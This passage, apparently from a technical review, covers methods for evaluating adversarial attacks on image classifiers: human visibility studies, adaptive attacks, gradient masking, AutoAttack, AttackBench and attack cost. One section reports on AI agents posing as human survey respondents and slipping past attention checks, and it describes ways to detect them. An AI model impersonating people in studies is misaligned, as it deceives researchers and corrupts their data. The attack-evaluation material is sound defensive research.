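The developers later tested a seventh attack, GA-DMI-FSA, on 50 more people. This attack is designed to fool models it has no access to, and it uses the smallest budget that works for each image. Its gap was 1.01, slightly below AdvPP's, and its success rate was only 3.6%.

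### How good is the ±0.2 margin?

The developers took the margin from their own data. They drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of the first three experiments and measured how much the average rating of real photographs varied. In the experiment with the widest range, the average ran from 0.75 to 1.11. The margin therefore reflects how much averages vary between groups of raters, but not how large a difference would matter.

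Medicine offers a better way to choose the margin. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of a 100 mm pain scale on which patients with back pain report feeling "slightly better" rather than "equal" after a change of 9 mm. Visibility studies could similarly include photographs with a known faint change, such as light compression, and use the difference in results between these and unchanged photographs as the margin.

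The simulations were also meant to show that 50 participants are enough. But any two groups of 50 drawn from the same 61 people share at least 39 of them, so their averages will agree more closely than those of two fresh groups would. The p-values for GA-DMI-FSA also suggest that 50 may be too few. They imply a standard error of about 0.21, so a 90% interval would extend 0.35 points on either side of the measured gap and could not fit inside ±0.2 even if that gap were zero. The standard error would probably be smaller for an attack that nobody can spot, because part of the variation comes from some people being better at spotting alterations than others. Still, researchers who expect to pass the test should calculate the sample size they need rather than assume that 50 will do.

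An attack can also pass on average when some of its images are visibly altered. If people rate 9% of the images two points lower because the changes are obvious, and the changes in the rest are undetectable, the average gap is 0.18 points, which may be small enough to pass.

### Careless raters and AI agents

Careless raters are a bigger problem in an equivalence test than in an ordinary one. Someone who clicks at random gives real and altered images the same average rating, which shrinks the measured gap between them. This makes a difference harder to find, which works against the researchers' claim in an ordinary test but supports it in an equivalence test. If 41% of raters answer at random, a true gap of 0.33 will be measured as about 0.19, which is inside the margin.

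In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tested 12 ways to detect AI agents posing as survey participants and used the five best on seven platforms. On Amazon's MTurk, 41% of respondents failed at least one of the five, compared with 6% on Prolific and 2.4% of people who took the survey in person. Some who failed may have been people who looked up or pasted answers.

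SCOOTER's attention checks would probably not catch such agents. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers designed attention checks to catch inattentive people, and that language models can reliably follow complex instructions. A model that reads images can also read an instruction written on a photograph. The methods that worked for Zhang and colleagues included analysing typing patterns, asking questions that an AI answers too well, and placing instructions in transparent text that only software reads. Rating images requires no typing, so a visibility study would need to add a short written question to analyse typing patterns.

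### Vision-language models as stand-ins for raters

A *vision-language model* takes images and text and replies in text, so researchers can give it the same instructions as a human rater. SCOOTER used OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, to rate every image on the same five-point scale. This cost at most about $4.90 per attack, compared with $293 for a human study.

| Images | Mean GPT-4o rating | Rated on the correct side of zero |
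|---|---|---|
| Real | 1.81 | 95.8% |
| NCF | −1.50 | 94.7% |
| cAdv | −1.41 | 90.2% |
| SemAdv | −0.91 | 89.1% |
| DiffAttack | −1.51 | 88.7% |
| ACA | −0.63 | 61.4% |
| AdvPP | 0.50 | 29.5% |

The developers conclude that GPT-4o reliably detects four of the six attacks and can serve as a preliminary test. However, it misses most of AdvPP's images, for which a test on people is most needed.

GPT-4o's ratings are more useful when averaged. It could not identify which AdvPP images were altered, but it gave them a mean rating of 0.50, compared with 1.81 for real photographs. That gap of 1.31 is slightly larger than the human gap. A large gap from such a model is a reason to expect that people will notice the changes too, but a small gap is only weak evidence that they won't, because the model may miss changes that people see.

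Newer models may do better, but each would need its own comparison with people. In November 2026, *Lost in Read-out* tested five vision-language models on image quality and found that all five overweighted colourfulness and underweighted sharpness compared with human opinion. That bias could affect ratings of attacks that change colours.

The way researchers present the images also matters. GPT-4o received each image alone, which suits testing whether an image looks altered. To test closeness to an original, *VLIC* (2025) asks a model which of two reconstructions is closer, then repeats the question with the reconstructions swapped and combines the two answers. This cancels any preference for whichever image comes first. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (2026) checks whether a model's answers are consistent with each other and with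 those of other models, which a researcher can do before paying any raters.

### Why automated metrics seem to work in one study and fail in another

SCOOTER also compares human ratings with automated image-quality metrics. Some of these metrics compare the whole set of altered images with the whole set of real ones. When SCOOTER combines these set-level scores with TOPIQ, a per-image metric, NCF ranks best of the six attacks, though people found it the most obvious.

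They then tested 15 metrics that compare each altered image with its original, including SSIM and LPIPS. TOPIQ did best overall, but its rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.46 for SemAdv, 0.27 for DiffAttack and between −0.06 and 0.14 for the other four attacks. Fezza and colleagues, by contrast, found rank correlations of 0.94 for SSIM, 0.96 for the ℓ2 norm and 0.97 for the best metric they tested.

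Most of the disagreement probably comes from the range of alterations. Fezza and colleagues chose attack strengths that ran from invisible to very annoying and calculated one correlation over all of them. Almost any measure of size can tell a faint change from a severe one. SCOOTER's correlations are for one attack at one setting, where the images differ much less. If r is the correlation over the full range, and the spread of the metric shrinks to a fraction u of its former size while the noise in the ratings stays the same, the correlation becomes

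$$r'=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}.$$

With r = 0.95 and u = 0.1, r′ is 0.29. r′ is lower than r because the images now differ too little for the metric to rank them well, not because the metric has become worse.

*Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) shows a similar drop for vision-language models. GPT-4o-mini's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.92 with people's across 56 conditions with seven kinds of alteration, but only 0.25 across the eight conditions that changed the background. The 0.25 figure is very uncertain because it comes from so few conditions. For most other kinds of alteration, the correlation stayed above 0.8.

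Noise in the ratings lowers SCOOTER's correlations further. Each image in Fezza and colleagues' study had 18 ratings, while SCOOTER's NCF images had fewer than two on average, so each score depends heavily on who rated the image. Noise cannot be the whole explanation, because TOPIQ's correlation was still only 0.10 on AdvPP's images, which had about ten ratings each. Participants in the two studies also answered different questions. Fezza and colleagues showed people the original, so their ratings measured what these metrics are designed to predict. SCOOTER's participants judged whether a photograph looked real, and a recoloured car can differ greatly from the original and still look real.

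Metrics can help researchers tune an attack's strength or reject a bad setting, but testing whether the attack's images look real still requires people.

### Limits of the SCOOTER results

None of the first six attacks had a norm budget, so their results can't be used to judge how visible PGD is at 4/255. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* includes a small test of norm-bounded images. Participants labelled 25 clean and 25 altered images, and called 42% of the altered ones perturbed at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. They also mislabelled more of the clean images at 8/255 than at 16/255, so some of that 27.4% was probably guesswork. The useful comparison is between the shares of altered and clean images that people call perturbed.

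The attacks targeted a single model, trained to resist ℓ∞ changes up to 4/255, and the developers used photographs that it classified correctly with high confidence. Both choices probably led to larger changes than an ordinary model would require. The developers ran the altered images through four ordinary models and found almost no relation between how visible the changes to an image were and how many of those models it fooled. This result doesn't show how visible the changes would have been if the attacks had targeted an ordinary model.

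Participants in SCOOTER used their own screens at home, whereas Fezza and colleagues fixed the lighting, monitor and viewing distance according to an international standard. The current edition of that standard is the ITU's *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023). The median age in SCOOTER was 29, and South Africans were overrepresented. Participants could earn a place on a leaderboard and all knew that some images were altered, so they were probably more alert than someone scrolling through photographs.

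Some attacks also process an image in ways unrelated to fooling the model. AdvPP, for example, generates 256 × 256 pixel images, while the real photographs kept their original dimensions. If that makes the altered images blurrier, people may be noticing the blur rather than the adversarial change. A control group of clean images processed the same way would separate the two effects.

### What eight raters can show

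Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, asked eight people to judge, one image at a time, whether each was original or modified. They used 50 clean images and 50 from each of four attacks. People judged 91.5% of the clean images to be original, compared with 57.0% for DiffAttack, 19.2% for GI-FGSM, 19.0% for their own attack, LTA, and 11.5% for P2FA.

The clean images are a better baseline than the 50% that the paper gives as the chance level. Comparing DiffAttack's images with chance might suggest that people could not recognize them, but they scored more than 34 points below the clean images.

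If everyone judged every image, each percentage is based on 400 judgments, and the simple formula gives DiffAttack an interval of about ±5 points. But the judgments come from only eight people, and if their individual rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, the interval is about ±13 points. A difference as large as the one between DiffAttack and P2FA would still be convincing. The nearly identical results for LTA and GI-FGSM do not show that the two attacks are equally visible. Shaar and colleagues call the study a directional signal.

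Eight people are far too few for an equivalence test. Lakens gives an approximate formula for the number of participants when each person rates both kinds of image. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success when the true gap is zero, it comes to

$$n\approx\frac{8.6}{d^2},$$

where d is the margin divided by the standard deviation of individual people's gaps. If that standard deviation is 0.6 points, a margin of 0.2 gives d = 1/3 and requires about 77 people. With eight people, the margin would have to be larger than the standard deviation itself. The formula also ignores differences between images, so it is a minimum.

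DiffAttack appears in both studies, with different results. People judged 57% of its images original in Shaar and colleagues' test, but SCOOTER's participants gave its images an average of −1.39 on a scale that ends at −2. SCOOTER's tougher victim model and the training its participants received are two likely reasons. A visibility result therefore applies only to the attack settings and victim model tested.

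Studies can also collect more ratings on fewer images. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), 72 people each rated 25 original and 75 altered face images. Every group of four covered all 400 images, so each image received 18 ratings. This design is better for finding out which images people recognize as altered. SCOOTER covers many more images with fewer ratings each, which is better for a claim about an attack in general.

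### Cost, and when to skip the study

A SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack, including payments to people who fail the checks. This is modest compared with the rest of the work, since generating the ACA images alone would take about 124 hours on a GPU. There is little excuse for leaving the study out of a paper whose main claim is that people will not notice its attack.

Many papers do not need a human study of visibility. A robustness claim for a stated norm and budget depends only on that norm. A study is also unnecessary if nobody looks at the inputs, or if the attack is meant to be visible, like a printed sticker. If the researchers or a cheap model such as GPT-4o can easily detect an alteration, the researchers can call it visible without paying for a study. A paper that skips the study should describe its perturbations as small under the norm it used, not as "imperceptible".

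### What to report

- The exact question, and whether participants saw the original, for how long and on what kind of screen.
- The number of people recruited, the number excluded at each check, and the age, country and pay of those who remained.
- The victim model, the attack's settings and success rate, and whether people rated only successful images.
- The number of images of each kind and the number of ratings per image.
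- Results for clean images from the same session, with the same resizing and processing as the altered ones.
- For a claim of invisibility, the margin, the reason for it, proof that the researchers chose it in advance, and the 90% interval for the gap.
- The share of altered images that most raters recognized, since an average can hide a few obvious ones.
- The individual ratings, so that others can repeat the analysis with a different margin.

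## Showing that the attack was strong enough

A robust accuracy of 48% may mean that a defense resists attack on about half of the test images, or only that the attack was weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-evaluated a CIFAR-10 defense with that score, a group of networks trained to make diverse predictions. They kept the ℓ∞ budget at ε = 0.01 on the 0–1 scale and changed only the attack.

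| Attack (each row adds to the one above) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD with 10 steps of ε/10, as in the original paper | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per picture | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining pictures | 0% |

The original settings ran PGD for ten steps of ε/10. These steps add up to exactly ε, so a pixel that starts at its original value can change by the full ε only if all ten steps go in the same direction.

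### How attacks fail

The simplest cause of a weak attack is too few steps. *Gradient masking* is harder to spot. It occurs when a model's gradients no longer lead an attack to errors that exist within the budget, although an attacker who searches in some other way could still find them.

Some defenses, such as k-winners-take-all, mask gradients on purpose. K-winners-take-all sets all but the k largest values in each layer to zero, so a tiny change to the picture can make the network's scores jump. The gradient at one point therefore poorly predicts the scores a short distance away. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the defense using a smoother gradient, estimated from 20,000 small changes to the picture, and the network's accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%.

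Gradient masking can also happen by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found it in networks trained on voting data. These networks were often so confident that their gradients rounded to zero. *Auto-ART* cites work showing that TRADES, a well-established adversarial training method, masks gradients at certain batch sizes and learning rates.

If a defense is random, the standard fix for the attack is *expectation over transformation* (EoT), which averages the gradient over many random draws. If a defense contains a step with no usable gradient, such as JPEG compression, the standard fix is *backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA), which runs the real step forward but uses a simple substitute when computing the gradient. The usual substitute treats the step's output as equal to its input.

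An attack can also be weak because it optimizes for the wrong goal. One defense that Tramèr and colleagues studied had a separate detector for each label, and an attacker needed to fool only the detector for the label the classifier chose. The original attack optimized against all the detectors at once. Targeting one wrong label at a time, and only that label's detector, lowered accuracy from 30% to 11%.

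Finally, an attack can find an adversarial example and then discard it. PGD may reach a misclassified picture at step 40, return to a correctly classified one by step 50, and output only the last picture. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) reports this flaw in the PGD code of the four most-used Python attack libraries. In a repeat of the original test of one defense, the attack had found and then lost an adversarial example for 33% of the pictures.

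### Adaptive attacks and the thirteen defenses

An *adaptive attack* is designed against a particular defense, using knowledge of how that defense works. Carlini and colleagues call adaptive attacks the most important part of a defense paper, because existing attacks and their default settings were tuned on earlier defenses and may fail on a new one for reasons unrelated to robustness.

According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defense papers tested adaptive attacks in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defenses from three leading conferences and got past all of them. The developers of twelve replied and confirmed the results. The thirteen were selected to cover different ideas rather than sampled at random, so the result does not give a failure rate for the field. It does show that a paper could include an adaptive attack and still not evaluate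 its defense soundly.

The attacks that worked used known techniques and were simpler than the ones they replaced. Many of the original papers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to the new defense. Others had built complicated losses with several parts, any of which could go wrong.

An attack can defeat a defense without reducing its accuracy to zero. One defense blends each input with random other pictures before classifying it. The accuracy of its strongest version, which also used adversarial training, fell from 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of adversarial training alone. The blending had added almost nothing, but the adversarially trained network was still fairly robust.

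### Checks that any evaluation can run

Carlini and colleagues list checks that can expose a weak attack without anyone having to find a better one. Each checks for a property that a strong attack must have, or nearly always has.

*More steps should not help.* If doubling the number of iterations raises the success rate, the shorter attack had not finished. An unchanged success rate is weaker evidence that it had, because the attack may be stuck. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 iterations at each of seven fixed step sizes and found that its loss tended to level off below what a better attack reached. Evaluators should therefore vary the step size too.

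*A larger budget should help.* If the success rate falls as ε grows, the attack is too weak, because the larger budget includes every perturbation the smaller one allows. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reported success rates that did not rise steadily with ε on one of its networks, which is another sign of masking.

An attack with an unlimited perturbation budget should succeed 100% of the time, because it can replace the original with any input. Tramèr and colleagues used this check on a defense for speech recognition. The original paper's attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the distortion, which convinced them that the attack contained an error. After they corrected several details, including how the attack calculated part of its loss, it succeeded every time with small distortions. Another paper had reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, where accuracy should be no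 better than chance. Tramèr and colleagues' attack lowered that defense's accuracy from 57% to 5% at a budget of 0.031.

*Gradient attacks should beat gradient-free ones.* A gradient-free attack uses only the model's outputs. A gradient attack has more information, so if it does worse, its gradients are probably misleading. In Croce and Hein's results, a gradient attack left one CIFAR-10 defense with 89.48% robust accuracy, while a gradient-free attack left it with 35.82%. The same gradient method with a different loss reduced it to 0%.

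It is less alarming when a gradient-free attack beats gradient attacks by a small margin. On eight of the nine MNIST models in that study, the gradient-free attack beat every gradient attack by between 0.6 and 5.6 points, yet most of those models kept more than 85% accuracy under all the attacks combined. In such cases, the reported figure should include the gradient-free attack.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend trying at least 10,000 random perturbations on each picture and transferring adversarial examples from a similar model. Both should succeed less often than a white-box attack. The comparison should cover individual pictures as well as averages, because an attack with the better average can still fail on pictures where a cruder method succeeds.

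### Six automatic tests

Pintor and colleagues turned such checks into six tests that a program can run on each input:

| Indicator | When it raises an alarm | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it gives an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by at least 10% on average across 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | EoT |
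| Silent success | The last point fails, but an earlier one succeeded | Return the best point |
| Incomplete optimization | At least 1% of the total improvement in the loss came in the last 10 steps | More steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The input fools a stand-in model but not the real defense | Attack the whole defense |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no size limit | Change the loss |

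The transfer test matters when an attack leaves out part of a defense. The developers of one JPEG-based defense attacked the network without the compression step, then fed the resulting images to the full system, so the images were made to fool a different model from the one being defended.

Evaluators run the first two tests on a few inputs before the attack, because useless gradients would waste the whole run. The next three tests use the record of the attack's steps. The last test requires an extra attack on a few inputs.

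Pintor and colleagues applied the tests to seven defenses, with 100 inputs each, and repaired the attacks as the alarms indicated. Robust accuracies that had ranged from 32% to 95% fell to between 0% and 9%. Two evaluations that they considered sound raised no alarms. Because they picked most of the defenses for having known errors, the results are good evidence that the tests catch familiar mistakes but weak evidence about how often they raise false alarms.

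Pintor and colleagues also tested six models that were thought to be robust, and the unconstrained attack failed on at least one picture for every model. They concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable, which seems too strong. For a model by Carmon and colleagues, the unconstrained attack failed on three or four of ten pictures, but the lower of the two robust accuracies they measured, 55% on 100 pictures, is within sampling error of the 59.5% that Croce and Hein had found on the full test set with a larger set of attacks. The failures were much more informative for a model by Stutz and colleagues, which kept 90% accuracy while the unconstrained attack failed on all ten pictures. Scionis and colleagues later ran AutoAttack on what appears to be the same defense, at the same ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and its accuracy was 0%. Failures of the unconstrained attack are a reason to investigate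 an evaluation, but as Pintor and colleagues say themselves, the absence of failures does not rule out a stronger attack.

### AutoAttack's four parts

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that evaluators would have nothing to tune. It runs four attacks in order, passing on only the pictures that earlier ones failed to break:

1. *APGD with cross-entropy loss.* Auto-PGD (APGD) is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It runs for 100 iterations.
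2. *APGD with a targeted DLR loss.* This runs once for each of the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.
3. *FAB.* This minimum-norm attack looks for the nearest point with a wrong label, again for nine labels in turn.
4. *Square Attack.* This gradient-free attack changes random squares of the picture and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

APGD starts with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range. At set checkpoints (the first two after 22 and 41 of the 100 iterations), it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. On 32 of 43 models, APGD with cross-entropy loss beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD.

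The second loss is there because the gradient of cross-entropy, which depends on the model's probabilities, can round to zero when the model is very confident. The *difference of logits ratio* (DLR) uses the model's raw scores z instead:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here y is the correct label, and π₁ and π₃ are the labels with the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 5 for the correct label, 3 for the next and 1 for the third, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves the loss at −0.5, so inflating the scores doesn't make the gradient vanish. The loss becomes positive when another label scores higher than the correct one.

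DLR also has weaknesses. It needs at least three classes, so *Busting the Paper Ballot*, whose networks have two outputs, uses a modified form. Pintor and colleagues also found a defense that gave nearly equal scores to unusual inputs, which made DLR's denominator almost zero. The defense kept 20% accuracy against APGD with DLR but 2% with cross-entropy.

The last two of AutoAttack's four attacks matter mainly when something is wrong with the model's gradients. In *Less Is More*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) added the attacks one at a time. On three ordinary robust models, the first two attacks found nearly all the adversarial examples that the full set found. On a fourth model, which masks its gradients, adding Square Attack raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%.

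### What a fixed set of attacks cannot show

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defenses, and later results support that description. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) introduces an attack that adapts its starting points to each model and drops images that seem too hard to attack. On nearly 50 defenses, it always found a lower robust accuracy than existing methods, with about a tenth of the iterations. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) cites evidence that methods of this kind still overestimate the robustness of defenses that combine several models.

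AutoAttack can be much weaker than a hand-designed attack against unusual defenses. It reduced the accuracy of a k-winners-take-all network to 18.5%, while the attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for this defense reduced it to 0.16%. Of the four defenses tested with both AutoAttack and hand-designed attacks, AutoAttack only partly broke two that the hand-designed attacks broke completely. AutoAttack also cannot run directly on many systems that reject suspicious inputs.

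No fixed set of attacks will be enough because, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, for any given attack someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. This can happen without bad faith. A team that keeps adjusting its defense until it scores well against AutoAttack may end up with one that stops AutoAttack but not other attacks. RobustBench invites outside evaluations with adaptive attacks for this reason, according to a copy of its documentation at Ecosyste.ms.

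### AttackBench: comparing attacks with the best known result

AutoAttack does not indicate how much it missed. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues address this by running many attacks on the same model and keeping, for each input, the smallest successful perturbation that any of them finds. They treat these perturbations as the results of a hypothetical best attack, a\*, and score the real attacks against it. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and the original developers' code.

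AttackBench limits each attack to 2,000 passes through the model per input, counting forward and backward passes together. An attack that makes one of each per step can therefore run for 1,000 steps. A wrapper around the model counts the passes. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a zero gradient, so the program keeps running but makes no more progress. Because AttackBench keeps the best adversarial example found, its scores do not penalize code that returns its last point instead of its best.

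The *optimality* of attack a on one model is

$$\xi_a=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_a}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_{a^*}}$$

where ρ is clean accuracy, ε₀ is the smallest budget at which a\* breaks every input, and A is the area under an attack's robustness curve up to ε₀. The product ρε₀ is the area for an attack that never succeeds within ε₀. Optimality is therefore the share of the best attack's reduction in area that attack a achieves, and a second score averages it over all the models.

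If a model correctly classifies four pictures with best known distances of 2, 4, 6 and 8, then ρ = 1, ε₀ = 8 and the best attack's area is the mean distance, 5. An attack that finds distances of 2, 6 and 8 on the first, second and fourth pictures but fails on the third has an area of (2 + 6 + 8 + 8)/4 = 6, because the failure counts as 8. Its optimality is (8 − 6)/(8 − 5), or 67%.

If someone adds an attack to the pool that finds distances of 1 and 2 on the first two pictures, the best area falls to 4.25. The old attack's optimality falls to 2/3.75, or 53%, even though its own results haven't changed, because AttackBench measures optimality against the best results in the pool.

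No real attack scored 100%, so even the best attacks missed smaller perturbations that others found. The targeted version of APGD scored highest under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, at 97.6%, and the best score under ℓ1 was 93.2%. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size, which agrees with Croce and Hein's criticism of ordinary PGD.

### The same attack in different libraries

APGD, an improved form of PGD, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 under ℓ1 in its developers' code but 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a widely used library. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to one default setting, the number of random starting points, which is five in ART and one in the original code.

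More restarts usually make an attack stronger, but here they used up the passes allowed. AttackBench's search for a minimum distance tries up to ten values of ε, which leaves about 200 passes for each, enough for one run of 100 iterations. Five such runs would take 1,000 passes, so the attack could reach the overall limit after two values of ε, before it had tried the smaller ones. ART's version still succeeded on 98.8% of inputs at some distance. The 26% is a fair score for ART's defaults under this limit, but it doesn't show that ART's APGD would do badly at one fixed ε with no limit on passes.

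An attack's original code can be weaker than another implementation. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, APGD scored 39.1% in the developers' code and 97% in the AdvLib library. The developers' code used cross-entropy loss by default, and AdvLib used DLR. If a paper says only "we ran APGD", readers can't tell which version it used.

TorchAttacks' version of the DeepFool attack crashed on certain labels, and one attack in the Foolbox library crashed under ℓ0. Poor default settings are harder to notice than crashes because they still produce a normal-looking number.

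### Attack ensembles

Scionis and colleagues built their ensembles from a pool of seven minimum-norm attacks, including their own adaptation of APGD, and added restarts and targeted runs. A program then built an ensemble for each norm. At each step, it gave more passes to the attack that would raise average optimality most per extra pass, until it had allocated 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes in total.

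They chose the combinations using 17 defenses and tested them on 13 others. AutoAttack works at one ε at a time, so they ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines to get a curve. These are the results of the 12,000-pass ensembles on the 13 held-out defenses:

| Norm | Matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole curve | Matched or beat it at the usual budget | Average robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack's at that budget |
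|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

A lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. The ensembles' advantage is clearest under ℓ2, where one ImageNet defense had a robust accuracy of 20.3% against AutoAttack and 15.5% against an ensemble. Under ℓ∞ at the usual budget, AutoAttack leads by an average of two images in 1,000 and by nine at most. Over the whole curve under ℓ∞, the two optimality scores differ by less than half a percentage point for most defenses, so linear interpolation between AutoAttack's ten budgets could affect some of the comparisons.

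Part of the difference arises because AutoAttack searches for any error within one ε, while the ensembles use their passes to lower the whole curve. An evaluator who can run both should do so and count a picture as broken if either succeeds, which can only tighten the bound.

The ensembles typically score above 98% on optimality, but this score is again measured against the best results in the pool. All the attacks in the pool use gradients, so if a defense masked its gradients well enough to make every attack fail, the best of them would still score 100%. Scionis and colleagues suggest adding gradient-free attacks.

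The same caution applies to a shortcut they propose for comparing defenses. They argue that an evaluator can immediately reject a new defense if it does worse after 4,000 passes than an old one does after 12,000, because more passes would only lower the new one's curve further. This reasoning holds for the measured curves, but the old defense's curve is also only an upper bound. Without a proof of robustness, an attack from outside the pool might lower it below the new one's.

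### What to report

The ART example shows why a paper should name the attack's library and version and list every setting, including defaults. For PGD, these settings are the loss, step size, number of iterations, number of restarts, starting point and whether the code returns the best point or the last. Researchers should also release the defense's code and trained weights. Carlini and colleagues mention a team that spent five times as long rebuilding other people's defenses as it did evaluating them.

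Readers also need to know how much effort went into the attack. The standard AutoAttack lowered the published robust accuracy of every deterministic model it was tested on except one, and the paper that introduced that model had used PGD with 200 iterations and 180 restarts. A useful account of tuning gives the number of settings tried, the range of each and the number of inputs used to choose among them. If a paper compares its own attack with older ones, it should give the same details for the older attacks, because a tuned attack will often beat an untuned one regardless of which method is better.

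A convergence plot shows success rate against iterations, with a separate line for each step size, and should extend well past the point where the lines flatten. Results for a very large budget and for a gradient-free attack can go beside it, with the number of images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeded.

A paper on a new defense should explain which parts of the defense might obstruct an ordinary attack and how the evaluators changed the loss or the gradient to deal with each one. It should include the adaptive attacks that failed as well as the best one. Tramèr and colleagues complain that earlier work usually showed only the final, successful attack, which gave others little idea of how to find one for the next defense.

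## Attack cost: counted work and time on a shared GPU

Most attacks get stronger when they can compute for longer, so a success rate means little without knowing how much computation the attack used. Some papers count the attack's work, for example as passes through the model, and this count is nearly the same on any machine. Others report *wall-clock time*, the time from the start to the end of a run, which also depends on the machine, its temperature and the other jobs running on it.

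### Iterations, passes and arithmetic

Attacks do different amounts of work in each iteration. Ordinary PGD makes one forward and one backward pass. Cinà and colleagues found implementations of two other attacks that compute the gradients of two scores separately and then subtract them. That takes two backward passes when one would be enough.

An iteration count can understate how much computation an attack uses, as it does for LTA, the attack by Shaar and colleagues. LTA adjusts the compressed code that an image generator's decoder turns into a picture. In each of its 150 steps, LTA decodes the picture once, makes four randomly resized and cropped copies, and runs each copy forward and backward through the classifier. This adds up to 600 forward and 600 backward passes through the classifier, four times as many as 150 iterations of PGD. LTA also makes 150 passes in each direction through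 the decoder, which a count of classifier queries omits.

A count of arithmetic operations (additions and multiplications) would include the decoder. Suppose one decoder pass takes as much arithmetic as ten classifier passes, and a backward pass takes as much as a forward pass. A step of LTA then takes as much arithmetic as 28 classifier passes, and a step of PGD takes as much as two.

Papers need to count forward and backward passes separately. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, Cinà and colleagues recorded 256 forward and 255 backward passes for the DeepFool attack in the Foolbox library, but 269 forward and 1,341 backward passes for the same attack in ART. A paper that counted only forward passes would show almost no difference. Separate counts also matter to a black-box attacker, who can make only forward passes and may have to pay for each one.

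Two attacks with the same number of forward and backward passes can require different amounts of arithmetic. A backward pass that computes only the picture's gradient takes roughly as much arithmetic as a forward pass. If the code also computes gradients for the model's weights, which an attack doesn't need, the backward pass takes about twice as much.

The number of arithmetic operations is a poor guide to running time when a GPU spends most of its time moving data. *Understanding GPU Resource Interference One Level Deeper* (Elvinger, Strati et al., 2025) cites a Microsoft report in which one stage of running a language model used less than 10% of a GPU's computing capacity because fetching data from memory was the bottleneck.

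| What a paper counts | What the count misses |
|---|---|
| Iterations | Extra passes within an iteration, restarts, searches over ε |
| Passes through the target model | The model's size, other networks, work outside any network |
| Arithmetic operations | Moving data, waiting, inefficient code |

The number of passes is usually the best main measure of cost for comparing attacks on the same model. Attacks such as LTA that use other networks also need an operation count or a separate pass count for each network.

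### Why AutoAttack's cost varies

AutoAttack stops working on a picture as soon as one of its attacks succeeds, so its cost depends on the model. Scionis and colleagues recorded its average number of queries per picture, counting passes in both directions, for their 13 held-out defenses:

| Norm | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 219 | 3,682 |
| ℓ2 | 372 | 7,006 |
| ℓ∞ | 192 | 6,691 |

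Nearly all of this variation comes from the share of pictures that survive. For all 39 combinations of defense and norm, the recorded average is within 8% of

$$\text{queries per picture}\approx 190+96\times(\text{robust accuracy in percent}).$$

AutoAttack used an average of 192 queries per picture on the defense with 0% robust accuracy and 7,006 on the one with 71.1%. The formula implies that it uses about 190 queries on a picture it breaks and about 9,800 on one it doesn't. AutoAttack breaks most of the pictures it can break early in its sequence, while the rest go through all four attacks, including up to 5,000 queries from Square Attack alone.

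Anyone who claims that a new attack needs "fewer queries than AutoAttack" therefore has to name the models. The largest ensemble that Scionis and colleagues built has a fixed budget of 12,000 queries per picture. That is more than 60 times as many as AutoAttack uses on the weakest defense, but only about 1.7 times the 7,006 it uses on another. The ensemble also produces a whole robustness curve with those queries.

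Early stopping can reduce passes much more than running time, because GPUs process pictures in batches. Suppose that in a batch of 128 pictures, the attack succeeds on 127 after 10 iterations and on the last after 1,000. The average is about 18 iterations per picture, but the batch still needs 1,000 iterations one after another. Code that keeps the finished pictures in the batch does nearly as much computation as an attack without early stopping. Code that removes them does much less arithmetic but leaves most of the GPU idle. A paper should state which version it used and whether its counts include passes on finished pictures.

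### Averages over successes only

Many attack papers report the mean number of queries over successful attempts. Like an average perturbation size over successes, it favours attacks that give up on difficult pictures. Suppose two attacks run on the same ten pictures with a limit of 5,000 queries each:

- Attack A breaks five pictures in 200 queries each and four in 3,000 each, and fails on one.
- Attack B breaks the five easy pictures in 300 queries each and fails on the other five.

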